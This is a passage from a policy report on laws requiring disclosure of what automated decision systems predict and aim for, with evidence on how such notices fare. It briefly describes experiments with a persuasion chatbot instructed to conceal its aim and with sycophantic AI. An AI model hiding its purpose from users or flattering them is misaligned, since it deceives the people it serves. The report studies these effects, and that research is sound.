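California's regulations on automated decision-making technology, issued under the state's consumer privacy law, also become enforceable for existing systems on January 1, 2027. Before using the technology, a business must give people a notice that explains the specific purpose of using it. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists what people can request after a decision: the system's specific purpose, how it processed their information, the output, the outcome and how the business used the output. Businesses must not describe the purpose in generic terms.

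Californians get the notice early enough to act on it. Unless an exception applies, they can opt out of the automated process and have the business decide in another way. Someone choosing between a model and a human reviewer would want to know what the model predicts. A tenant who has always paid on time but has a history of short leases would do well under a model that predicts missed rent and badly under one that predicts how long tenants stay.

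It is unclear whether California's requirement to state a "specific purpose" would tell people the system's objective. "To decide whether to approve your application for an apartment" names the decision and the person it affects, so it is not generic, but it doesn't say what the system estimates. The duty to explain how the system processed someone's information might reveal more. As with the Court of Justice's "procedure and principles actually applied", it is hard to give an intelligible explanation without saying what the output estimates. An explanation of how the business used the output should usually include the cutoff too, so California's access right may reveal more of the objective than the purpose requirement does.

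Far fewer people will have these rights than in Colorado. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the regulations apply only when a system substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a reviewer understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Smaller businesses are exempt, and the regulations do not cover insurance or public benefits. They list lending as a covered area, but California's privacy law exempts most of the data that lenders handle under federal financial privacy law and the FCRA. An applicant for a car loan may therefore learn no more about the lender's objective in California than under Colorado's draft.

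### The file and the person under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 has the most direct requirement to state a system's objective. It classes systems as high-risk when organizations use them for purposes such as recruiting staff, assessing creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, or deciding on public benefits. The developer, which the act calls the provider, must prepare a technical file for each system. Annex IV requires the file to include the system's general logic, the key design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the system is designed to optimise for".

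An honest answer would have to give the training objective. The Allegheny tool's developers would have misled readers by writing "child safety", because they had trained the tool to predict court-ordered removal. The requirement to disclose design choices and the reasons for them is also valuable, and resembles the documentation that Selbst and Barocas recommend.

The developer keeps this file for regulators and the bodies that check compliance. Article 86 instead gives the people the system assesses a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and "the main elements of the decision taken". They have this right when a deployer relied on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affected them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if the decision was not fully automated, so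 it would help the credit union applicant whose case went to a loan officer. But a deployer could describe the score's role and the main facts against the applicant without mentioning what the score predicts.

The deployer may not know what the system predicts, either. It receives instructions for use, which must cover the system's intended purpose and accuracy, but the act does not entitle it to the technical file. The act defines "intended purpose" as the use for which the developer intends the system, including its context and conditions, so "assessing the creditworthiness of loan applicants" would be enough. A public database will carry the same description. Deployers must also inform people that they are subject to a high-risk system, and the act's introductory text adds that this notice should include the intended purpose. All of these disclosures describe the system's task, but the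 information about what it predicts stays in the technical file.

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to begin on August 2, 2026. They will now begin on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 86 relies on the same list of high-risk uses, so it is unlikely to help much before the duties for those uses begin.

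### Workers in Italy and on EU platforms

Since August 2022, Italy's "transparency decree" has required employers to tell workers and their unions about automated systems that affect hiring, pay, the allocation of work, monitoring or dismissal. Employers must disclose the systems' purposes and aims, their logic, the main parameters used to program or train them, and their accuracy, including the metrics used to measure it.

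The requirement to disclose accuracy may reveal more than the requirement to disclose purposes. An employer can give "efficient scheduling" as a purpose, but it cannot sensibly claim that a system is 85% accurate without saying what the system predicts. If the answer is "whether a worker will turn up for a shift", the worker has learned the target variable. A drafter who expected deployers to be evasive about purposes could get the same information by requiring them to state what the system predicts and how accurately.

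In 2023 Italy limited the duty to fully automated systems, which revived the incentive to have a manager approve each decision. Workers whose manager actually considers the cases now have no right under this decree to learn what the software is for.

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Member states had to write it into national law by December 2, 2026. If a platform uses a system to monitor these people, it must disclose "the aim of the monitoring". If it uses a system to make or support decisions about them, it must disclose the types of decisions, the data and "main parameters", the relative importance of those parameters, and the grounds for serious decisions such as closing an account, but it does not have to state the system's aim.

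Under the directive, drivers like those who sued Ola should be able to learn how heavily an "earnings profile" counts compared with distance or customer ratings, but not what the company is trying to achieve by using it. The weights are some evidence of that aim, particularly for drivers' representatives, who are entitled to detailed information and can compare it with many drivers' experience. The directive could easily have required companies to disclose the aim of both kinds of system.

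### Public bodies in France and online services in China

French law covers public bodies' decisions on matters such as taxes, benefits and school places. When an authority bases a decision about an individual on an algorithm, it must tell that person, state the purpose of the processing, and mention their right to learn more. On request, it must explain how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, the operations it carried out, and the parameters and weights as applied to that person. Since July 2020, fully automated decisions that lack the initial notice have been void.

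When officials write an algorithm by hand, its weights show what they value. A housing office might, for example, award ten points for each child and five for each year on the waiting list. Weights are much less informative when a model learned them from past cases. A benefits office might use such a model to select files for checking and give its purpose as "preventing errors". A claimant might learn that a recent separation added to their score. They could not tell from this whether the model predicted fraud, honest mistakes or the amount of money the office could recover. Only the last would explain why it never flagged people whom the office had underpaid.

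China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to tell users that they use such an algorithm and to publish its basic principles, purpose and main operating mechanisms. The rules cover search results, personalized feeds, and systems that assign work to people such as delivery riders. They mostly don't cover ordinary bank lending, but a separate privacy law lets people ask for an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect their interests.

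China's wording, which translates roughly as "purpose and intent", seems aimed at the deployer's goal. But a delivery company could truthfully publish "to match orders with nearby riders efficiently" without mentioning what the system gives up to be efficient. A rider could not learn from that statement how much slower the company would let deliveries be to keep them safe.

### How a stated purpose can leave out the target variable

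| Provision | Who is told | Operative words | What they reach | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado act | The person, before use and after an adverse outcome | "the role the covered ADMT played" | The task | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Colorado draft rules, August 2026 | The person, after an adverse outcome | "specific purpose" | The task; sometimes the target variable or a cutoff | Revised; final rules adopted November 19 |
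| California regulations | The person, before use and on request | "specific purpose" | The task; probably the target variable and cutoff through the access right | Compliance due January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Annex IV | Authorities | "designed to optimise for" | The training objective | Postponed to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The person, on request | "main elements of the decision" | Perhaps part of the decision rule | Little practical use before the high-risk duties begin |
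| Italian decree | Workers and unions | Purposes and aims; accuracy | The target variable, if the employer states accuracy properly | In force, for fully automated systems |
| Platform Work Directive | Platform workers, their representatives and, on request, authorities | "aim of the monitoring"; "main parameters" | Part of the decision rule | National laws due December 2, 2026 |
| French administrative code | The person, in the notice and on request | Purpose; parameters and weights | The decision rule, mainly for hand-written algorithms | In force |
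| Chinese rules | Users and the public | Purpose and intent | The deployer's goal in general terms | In force |

The word "specific" requires a deployer to give detail, but the detail can be about the decision rather than what the system predicts. A landlord could state the purpose as "To set the security deposit for Unit 12 at 123 Main Street" and add the date, the size of the apartment and the name of the employee who reviewed the score, and the tenant would still not know what the score predicted.

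Even a notice that mentions a prediction can fail to identify the target variable. The Colorado draft, for example, describes a score for "likelihood of property damage". No database records damage directly, so the developer may have trained the model on whether earlier landlords kept part of a tenant's deposit. A tenant whose last landlord kept the deposit unfairly, then admitted the mistake in a letter, could do little with "property damage" except insist that they are careful. If the notice stated that the score predicts whether a landlord will keep part of the deposit, the tenant could send in that letter. Allegheny County's web page similarly refers to "harm", while its documentation specifies court-ordered removal.

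A drafter could avoid most of this by requiring disclosure of the recorded outcome the system predicts, and either omitting the word "purpose" or using it only for the deployer's goal. If the system is a scoring model, Annex IV's phrase could go into a notice to the person almost unchanged. A notice about a language model would instead need to describe the criteria in the deployer's instructions, which none of these provisions specifically requires.

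## How well existing notices have informed people

A notice informs someone only if the deployer sends it and puts something specific in it, and the person understands it and can use it. Requiring a landlord to state exactly what a tenant score predicts achieves little if the landlord never sends the notice or the tenant throws it away unread. Researchers know a good deal about how often deployers send notices and what they put in them, but much less about what readers understand.

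### Whether deployers send the notice

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and sex bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the notice must identify the job qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses. A candidate might learn that a tool assesses "communication skills", which is more than a US credit notice has to include about what a score measures.

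*Null Compliance* (2024) reports on a search for employers' audit reports and notices. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers, and their profiles on two job sites, as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice.

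The others did not necessarily all break the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer decides for itself whether this describes its hiring process, so two employers using the same software could reach opposite answers. An employer that decides the law doesn't apply need not tell anyone. Some of the 391 may not have used such tools, and others may have emailed their notices to applicants, which the students would not have seen because they did not apply for the jobs. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

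The researchers use the term "null compliance" for a situation in which an outsider can count the employers that have published something but cannot tell how many of the rest should have. The sample also came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about hiring in warehouses or restaurants.

The city also had trouble identifying noncompliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law up to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. All of these companies had published an audit, so neither review could identify employers that had failed to publish a required one.

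The comptroller's staff also called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full, but declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

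A rule on objectives could avoid part of this problem by not letting deployers exempt themselves in private. For example, it could require every employer that uses a scoring tool in hiring to publish either the tool's objective or a short statement of why the rule does not apply. If an employer published neither, anyone could spot the violation. Colorado's presumption that a score influenced a decision if the employer looked at it also makes it harder for employers to exempt themselves.

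Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's Local Law 144 but does little to fix the problems seen there. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that employers will have to notify people of a tool's purpose when its output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, but will not have to commission bias audits. Employers will presumably again be the first to decide whether the law covers a tool, and without required audits, outsiders will have fewer documents to look for.

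### Whether the notice contains anything specific

Only three of the New York notices mentioned the types of data the employer's tool used. European companies have been similarly vague, even when people asked them directly.

In *Please understand we cannot provide further information*, Wulf and Seizov (2022) describe how they and their colleagues exercised their GDPR rights by asking 100 companies and public bodies whose services they used how each one processed their data automatically and what the consequences were. Answers took just over three weeks on average. Thirty-one organizations said they made no automated decisions, and six gave answers too unclear to classify. Another 45 mentioned some automated processing but did not fully explain it. Only 18 fully explained what they did, how it worked and what it meant for the customer.

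The replies averaged about 650 words, or about 2,400 including the privacy policy that usually came with them. The total from one German online newspaper exceeded 19,000 words.

Twenty-two of the organizations disclosed that they checked customers' creditworthiness automatically. This is what they revealed about the method and the data:

| Description of the method | Organizations | How many also listed the types of data |
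|---|---|---|
| "Logistic regression" | 1 | 1 |
| "Mathematical-statistical procedure" | 9 | 3 |
| None | 12 | 3 |

SCHUFA, the German credit agency, wrote that it used "modern mathematical statistical procedures", which is true of practically every credit score. MisterSpex, an online shop, was the only organization that named its method. For customers who wanted to pay by invoice or bank transfer, it ran a logistic regression on their address and past payments to estimate the likelihood of payment problems. This notice roughly states the target variable. It doesn't define a payment problem, but a customer who read it would know that the shop was not, for instance, estimating how much they would spend.

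Wulf and Seizov graded the credit-scoring replies on whether they gave the method and the data, so a company could have done well without saying what its system predicted. They did not count how many organizations did say this. But if the 21 others would not describe the method, few of them can have said much about what their systems predicted.

Companies in the same industry gave very different answers. British Airways and Delta reported no automated processing. Ryanair described an algorithm that assigns seats to keep the plane balanced, and Lufthansa mentioned checks for creditworthiness and stolen cards. Wulf and Seizov think most airlines probably do all of these things, and blame the differences on the lack of a common standard for what to report. If so, a customer who compared the replies would wrongly conclude that Lufthansa relied on automation more than British Airways did. Companies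 have a reason to disclose less if a vague rule can make them look worse for being candid.

The study has important limits. The researchers chose organizations, mostly in Germany, where they and their colleagues already had accounts, and made the requests around 2020. They asked as ordinary customers, so many of the companies had probably made no decision about them that the GDPR requires companies to explain. The Court of Justice decided *SCHUFA* and CK's case after the study, so credit agencies should now be giving fuller answers.

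Home insurers were just as inconsistent about their prices. Between late 2018 and spring 2021, a research team had customers of 26 insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden ask for the logic behind their premiums. Two insurers never answered. Many of the others listed factors such as age and address but withheld the calculation as a business secret. One Finnish insurer argued that the duty to explain automated decisions did not apply because a price is an offer, not a decision. Another said the duty did not apply because an employee took part in the calculation.

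One Danish insurer gave a much better answer, explaining that the price went up or down with its estimate of the risk of a claim during the insurance period. This described the target variable in terms that most customers could follow. It did not cover the deployer's goal, so a customer would not know whether the insurer also charged more to people who seemed unlikely to switch. The exercise had only one customer per insurer and between four and seven insurers per country, so it cannot show which countries or types of company are more open.

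Neither Wulf and Seizov nor the insurance customers could check whether the answers were true. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating ad transparency mechanisms in social media*, found a way to check the explanations that Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button gives users for the advertisements they receive. They bought advertisements and aimed them at volunteers who had installed their browser extension, so they could compare the characteristics they had selected with Facebook's explanation.

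The explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. When the researchers selected several characteristics, Facebook showed the user only one, apparently the most common. An advertiser that wanted to target people by a sensitive characteristic could hide this by adding another that nearly everyone shared. Quartz's *Why am I seeing this ad explanations on Facebook are incomplete* reports that Facebook also suggested location as a possible reason when the researchers had not specified a location. Facebook answered that it aims to catch attempts at concealment when it reviews advertisements before they appear.

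An advertisement matters much less than a loan, and Facebook's explanations may have improved since 2018. But a lender's software also has to select a few factors from many, and an applicant is no better able than a Facebook user to see what it left out. Facebook's explanations also described only the advertiser's choice of audience. Facebook's own system helps decide who in that audience sees the advertisement, partly by predicting who will respond, but the explanations left out that system's goal.

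### Whether people read and understand the notice

In New York, even the students looking for the documents had trouble recognizing them. They typically clicked through 17 to 19 pages in searches that failed to find a notice or an audit report. Only 31% of the documents they thought might be audit reports actually were. Employers had mixed the reports in with privacy notices, diversity statements and financial audits. Some documents the students took for notices were statements that the employer did not use automated tools.

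The researchers judged that none of the 13 different audit reports they collected explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. The reports consisted mostly of tables of impact ratios, which compare the rate at which a tool selects one group with the rate for the group it selects most often. A candidate who read that the ratio for their group was 0.85 would know that the tool selected that group somewhat less often, but not what the tool selected for. Many Indigenous candidates had no figure for their group, because employers could omit groups that made up less than 2% of the data.

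The students had training that most job seekers lack, so ordinary applicants would probably find even fewer of the documents. But the students were working for extra credit rather than for a job they wanted. Their task was also only to find and identify the documents, not to understand them.

Plenty of evidence shows that people ignore long legal documents. Wulf and Seizov cite Marotta-Wurgler's analysis of the browsing records of 48,000 online shoppers, who spent almost no time on the pages that contained the terms and conditions. But people are probably more likely to read a refusal letter, because it is much shorter and arrives when they have just been denied something they wanted.

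There is surprisingly little evidence about whether people understand these letters, although American lenders have been sending them for about 50 years. The Federal Reserve Board's *Annual Report on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1979) presents a major survey of consumers' perceptions and a smaller inquiry among lenders. Taylor (1980), in *Meeting the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's Specificity Requirement*, discussed the duty to give specific reasons under both human judgment and statistical scoring. But a survey of perceptions does not test whether people understand the notices. Testing that would require giving people real notices and asking them what had counted against the applicant, whether the applicant had too much or too little of it, and what the lender was trying to predict.

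None of the research described here asked people what a system was trying to achieve, and there appears to be no study that measures whether any existing notice has taught people a system's objective. The idea is missing even from research on what people would like to know. Wulf and Seizov surveyed 835 British people, mostly frequent online shoppers, and asked how much they wanted businesses to tell them about algorithms that make decisions about them. They could choose one of four answers:

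| What the respondent wanted to know | Share |
|---|---|
| That an algorithm is in use | 21% |
| That an algorithm is in use, and its basic logic | 20% |
| The above, and the personal data it uses | 44% |
| The above, and the programming code | 15% |

Respondents could not ask for the objective, although some may have assumed that the "basic logic" would include it. The answers show that most people think they want a substantial explanation. They should be read cautiously, since ticking a box for more information takes no effort, and presumably not all of the 15% who asked for code would read it.

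In the same survey, Wulf and Seizov asked respondents whether an algorithm had ever made a decision about them, and 56% did not know. This suggests that a notice has to start with very basic facts, because people who don't know that a computer scored their application will not wonder what the score predicted.

### Whether people act on the notice

The best evidence that disclosure can change what people do comes from an experiment on credit scores. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) studied more than 400,000 people with student loans from Sallie Mae. Some of them received quarterly emails saying they could log on to the lender's website to see their FICO score, the most familiar credit score in the United States (NBER, *Borrowers Aware of FICO Scores Are Less Likely to Be Over-due*, 2019).

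Borrowers who received the messages made fewer late payments than the others, and their scores rose. A survey found that they were also less likely to overestimate their scores. This suggests that some people had thought their credit was better than it was and became more careful when they learned the truth. The effects were statistically significant, meaning they are unlikely to be due to chance, but in an experiment this large even a small improvement can be significant.

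Drafters can learn from what the lender sent. Each borrower's own score was a single number, the lender reminded them of it several times a year, and they had an obvious way to improve it. Most of the notices in New York and Europe had none of these features.

But the experiment was not about refusals, so it can't show whether people benefit from being told why they were refused. It also provides little evidence about disclosing objectives. A borrower can raise their score by paying on time without knowing that the score predicts default, whereas finding a lender with a different goal takes more effort.

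There is less evidence about whether people challenge decisions. When *Null Compliance* was published, its researchers knew of no complaints under the New York law. Cunningham and Witt report that the city had still received very few by June 2025. The low number could mean that employers were mostly complying, that applicants did not know a tool had assessed them, or that their complaints went to the wrong office. Given the results of the comptroller's test calls, misdirected complaints must explain at least part of it.

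New York applicants also had little to gain from complaining. They can't sue an employer under this law for failing to notify them. The notice must tell candidates that they can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it. A candidate who fully understood the notice might still have to accept the tool or apply elsewhere.

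In Wulf and Seizov's survey, 90% of respondents had never used their GDPR right to ask a company about their data. Thirteen percent did not know they had the right, and 77% had not felt the need to use it. Most of the 10% who had asked were satisfied with the answer. This partly supports Edwards and Veale's view that individual rights do little for most people. However, the question covered requests of every kind, and most of the 77% may never have been refused anything important by a computer, which would make their lack of interest reasonable.

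Neither the survey nor the New York figures measure how often people who receive the reasons for a decision use them to correct a mistake or get the decision reversed. That rate would be the most useful figure for a drafter, because even a low rate could justify a notice that costs almost nothing to send.

### The general case against mandated disclosure

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that requiring companies to disclose information is one of the most common forms of regulation and one of the least successful. For a disclosure to work, lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to present it well, and readers have to notice it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think at least one of these steps nearly always fails. Lawmakers also tend to consider each disclosure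 on its own, although people receive far more than they could ever read. And because disclosure seems cheap and few people oppose it, lawmakers can adopt it instead of a rule that would protect people.

*Null Compliance* reviews research on the limits of disclosure. By one estimate, reading the privacy information that companies expect people to read would take each person hundreds of hours a year. At best, policies based on disclosure and consent help some people some of the time, and they can backfire. For example, researchers found that equal-opportunity statements in job advertisements could reduce applications from minority candidates.

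New York City let employers decide whether its law covered them. Employers put the required documents where even trained students could not find them, and the documents explained little to anyone who did. The law also shows the danger of choosing disclosure over protection, because it requires employers to publish how much their tools favor one group over another but does not itself prohibit them from using a tool that heavily favors one group.

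The argument is weaker against a short notice that follows a refusal. Much of the evidence concerns documents that people receive before a transaction, when they have no reason to expect trouble and want to finish the transaction. Someone who has been refused a loan has a reason to read the letter, and it is the only document they have to read. A sentence about what the score predicts would add little to its length. Ben-Shahar and Schneider could fairly answer that the supporters of every disclosure say the same of theirs. A drafter who takes this seriously should consider removing something from the notice to make room.

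Another reply is that a disclosure can work even if hardly anyone reads it, because a company might stop doing something that it would be embarrassed to publish. There is some evidence of this in New York, where one employer told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in the city. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that other employers had also avoided the tools, even though the city had not taken action against anyone.

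It is hard to say whether this helped applicants. An employer that abandons a biased tool may replace it with a recruiter who is more biased, and no law requires the employer to publish an audit of the recruiter. An employer could also drop a fair tool because its lawyers did not want to deal with an audit.

Other employers seem to have responded by hiding the results. US agencies and courts often treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Of the 386 ratios in the published New York audits, only nine were below that level. But auditors interviewed for a related study said that many, and perhaps most, of the tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. The researchers also found one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8, though they could not determine why.

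Employers with bad results most needed to change their behavior, but they also had the strongest reason not to publish. The maximum fine for a violation is $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year, while a published report could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

This problem would be milder for a rule on disclosing objectives. Most lenders would have less to fear from publishing "This score predicts whether you will miss three payments" than from publishing an impact ratio of 0.6, which is evidence of discrimination. Lenders with an embarrassing objective, such as predicting which customers will pay the most in late fees, would still be tempted to describe it vaguely or claim that the rule did not cover them.

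The rule might also affect which systems deployers buy. An employer that had to ask a developer what a ranking tool predicts might dislike the answer and choose another tool. This would help applicants who never saw a notice, but there is no evidence yet of how often it would happen.

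## Writing and testing a notice that states the objective

No wording has been proven to work, so a drafter has to draw on experiments with chatbots, news feeds and human advisers, and then test the new notice. Before writing it, the drafter should decide which layers of the objective to state, who should receive each one, and when.

It helps to decide first what readers should be able to do after reading the notice. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology*, published in 2023 by the European regulation think tank CERRE, warns that transparency duties can turn into box-ticking, as some did under the GDPR. It recommends designing each explanation around its purpose, its reader and the situation in which they read it. A transparency playbook from Data Responsibly likewise has designers list each group's goals before they design anything. Someone refused a loan mainly needs to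 contest the decision or find a more suitable lender, whereas a regulator needs to judge whether the lender chose a defensible target.

### Which layers to state

The target variable is the most important item to include in the notice, because it takes one sentence to state and shows people what evidence would help them. The cutoff is most useful to people who narrowly missed it, but a lender can change it overnight, so someone has to keep the notice current. The deployer's goal can help people decide where to apply next, though a marketing department can easily turn it into a slogan. A sensible rule would always require the target variable. It would require the cutoff when a score decides the case, and the goal when it makes many decisions differ from what applicants would expect.

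Some evidence suggests that people want to know a system's goal. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people about either an algorithm that predicts job seekers' employment prospects or a health wristband for older people. Before deciding whether the system should go into use, participants could ask a researcher anything they liked. Of their nearly 390 questions, 18 were about the intention behind the system, such as one job counselor's question, "What did they expect from this algorithm?" Most of the 18 were about the employment algorithm.

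The eighteen questions about intention are a small share of the total, but many of the others came from a list the researchers handed out halfway through. That list, drawn from earlier work with expert users, had no question about intention, so participants thought of those questions themselves. People who saw high risks in a system tended to ask why anyone was deploying it, while those who saw low risks tended to ask how it worked. This suggests that refused applicants would care about the system's goal. However, none of the participants was responding to a real refusal, and nine of the 24 were professionals who might use such a system at work.

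Stating a system's goal is not much use without the other layers. Rader, Cotter and Cho (2018) gave people different explanations of Facebook's News Feed in *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency*. According to notes on the paper at jzhao.xyz, a "why" explanation gives the motivations behind a system without showing how it works, and a "how" explanation describes its reasoning and data. Every explanation they tested made people more aware of how the feed worked and helped them judge whether it was biased, but did less to help them judge whether its output was correct. An applicant told only that a lender wants profit would have the same difficulty, because they would not know what the lender had predicted about them and so could not tell whether it was wrong.

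The best evidence for stating an aim comes from a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot was the same for everyone, but participants saw one of three disclosures:

| What participants saw | Average rise in support for the policy (100-point scale) |
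|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| A label stating that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The label and the chatbot's actual instructions | 6.3 |

The label made practically no difference, although nearly 98% of those who saw it remembered it afterward. Almost everyone, including those who saw no label, already knew they were talking to an AI. But they didn't know the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method, and an order to hide its aim. This is a good argument against notices that disclose only that a deployer uses an automated system.

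Two other experiments are less encouraging. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had people choose a free e-book with help from a chatbot instructed to promote a random fifth of the titles. Without disclosure, 61.2% chose a promoted book. When the researchers warned people and marked the promoted books "Sponsored", 55.5% did, a difference that could be due to chance. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on AI that tends to flatter its users. Detailed labels about the flattery and its effects changed what people thought of the AI, but did not reliably make them less likely to be swayed by its advice.

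The wording may explain part of the difference. "Sponsored" shows that someone has an interest in a book, but the campaign's instructions showed people exactly what the chatbot would try to do to them. The tasks also differed, and a reader who wants a thriller may not mind that it is sponsored. The safest conclusion is that people can understand a disclosure, and even think less of the system because of it, without acting differently, so a test of a notice has to measure what people do as well as what they think.

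Deployers will also notice that people who read the campaign chatbot's instructions found its methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties than people who saw only the label. If a lender expects the same reaction to its goal, it will prefer to describe it vaguely, so the rule has to specify what counts as an answer.

### Who should receive each part

Cofone and Strandburg call public disclosure the "gold standard", but note that some details are useless to people without technical training. They suggest also disclosing to independent auditors, expert agencies and courts, and mention that unions and public interest groups could act as representatives and see material that others should not.

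CERRE distinguishes explanations of a whole system from explanations of a single result. The target variable and the deployer's goal describe the whole system and suit a public register, while an applicant's own estimate belongs in a private letter. Dividing the material this way also eases the tension between a short notice and a complete one. One possible division for a lender is:

| | Letter to the applicant | Public register | Regulator or auditor |
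|---|---|---|---|
| Target variable | One plain sentence | Exact definition and date adopted | Alternatives considered and reasons for rejecting them |
| Cutoff | The cutoff and the applicant's own estimate | Current and past cutoffs | Calculations behind them |
| Deployer goal | What it adds or leaves out that applicants would not expect | Full statement | Internal documents |
| Error profile | Link to the register | Rates overall and by group | Data and methods |

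A public register is a website where organizations describe the algorithms they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers in 2020, and the Dutch and British governments later created national ones. Journalists can use a register to compare many systems without applying for anything themselves, and applicants can still find the information there if they no longer have the letter.

British departments were slow to publish register entries even after the government made them compulsory in 2024. Registers like these cover public bodies, so they don't help people turned down by a bank or private employer. A form that requires only the reason for using a tool has the same gap as a law that requires only a statement of purpose. A register would need separate boxes for the recorded outcome, the cutoff and the goal, and some way to penalize organizations that leave them blank.

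An entry can also go out of date, especially if the system keeps learning. Suppose a lender's software adjusts its cutoff every week, using a reward signal that combines repayments with new business. A description from January might be wrong by March. In 2022 Thomas Gilbert and colleagues proposed documenting such systems in a reward report. The designers write down what they want the system to optimize and why, how they will measure success, what might go wrong, and when they will review the report. They log each later change.

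The log is the most useful part for someone contesting a decision, because they can look up the objective in force on the day they were refused. It would also have exposed the changes of target at CarCorp. But the idea is largely untested in lending and hiring, and a lender could bury an important change among hundreds of routine entries. A drafter could require a prominent new entry whenever the target variable, the reward signal or the stated goal changes, and leave small weekly adjustments to the log.

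### When to tell people, and who should tell them

A notice before the decision is most useful when people still have a choice, such as when Californians have the right to opt out of an automated process. Otherwise, the best place to state the target, the cutoff and any surprising goal is the refusal letter, because people are more likely to read it. Disclosure on request suits longer material, but it should not be the only form of disclosure because so few people ask.

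It also matters who discloses a goal. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) showed that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. People guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from better-informed advisers, some of whom earned more if the guess was too high. When the guessers learned of this incentive, those advisers exaggerated even more, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) report in *The Limits of Transparency* that the guessers earned less with disclosure than without it.

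Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found much the same when people estimated house prices in Pittsburgh. They also tested why. Some advisers exaggerated to offset the skepticism they expected, though a smaller group held back. People also judged deliberately misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came first. A lender might similarly feel freer to pursue profit at its customers' expense once it had disclosed that profit was its objective.

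Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, describes an experiment in which people chose between two dice with different prizes. One die was worth more than twice as much on average as the other, but some advisers earned a reward only if the person picked the worse one. When those advisers recommended the worse die, 52% of people took the advice if the reward was kept secret and 81% took it if the adviser disclosed the reward. After disclosure, people trusted the advice less, but they felt pressure to help the adviser and were uncomfortable turning the recommendation down.

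*Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain) found that when an adviser discloses a conflict of interest, people worry that rejecting the advice will look like an accusation. The worry persisted whether the disclosure was voluntary or legally required, but diminished when the disclosure came from an outside source. Loewenstein and colleagues add that people were less likely to follow bad advice if they had time to think or could decide in private.

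A refusal letter should still state the goal, since the applicant has no recommendation to follow and nobody to offend. Disclosure is more of a problem when a loan officer offers a smaller loan at a higher rate and mentions that the bank earns more on it, because the applicant may accept partly out of politeness. In such cases the bank should have to send the disclosure in writing, using the regulator's standard text, and give the applicant a few days to answer.

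Some laboratory studies of disclosure have had better results. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. This criticism may partly apply to the chatbot experiment, in which people read that the chatbot had orders to hide its aim. Few lenders would disclose anything so alarming, so a credit notice would probably have a smaller effect.

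### Writing the text

Companies already publish statements of their systems' goals, but many are too vague to help anyone. Meta says Facebook's goal is to show "posts from the people, interests, and ideas that you find valuable". It goes on to describe the signals and predictions the feed uses, but a reader can't learn from the goal alone whether the company counts a click, a comment or a long pause on a video as a sign of value.

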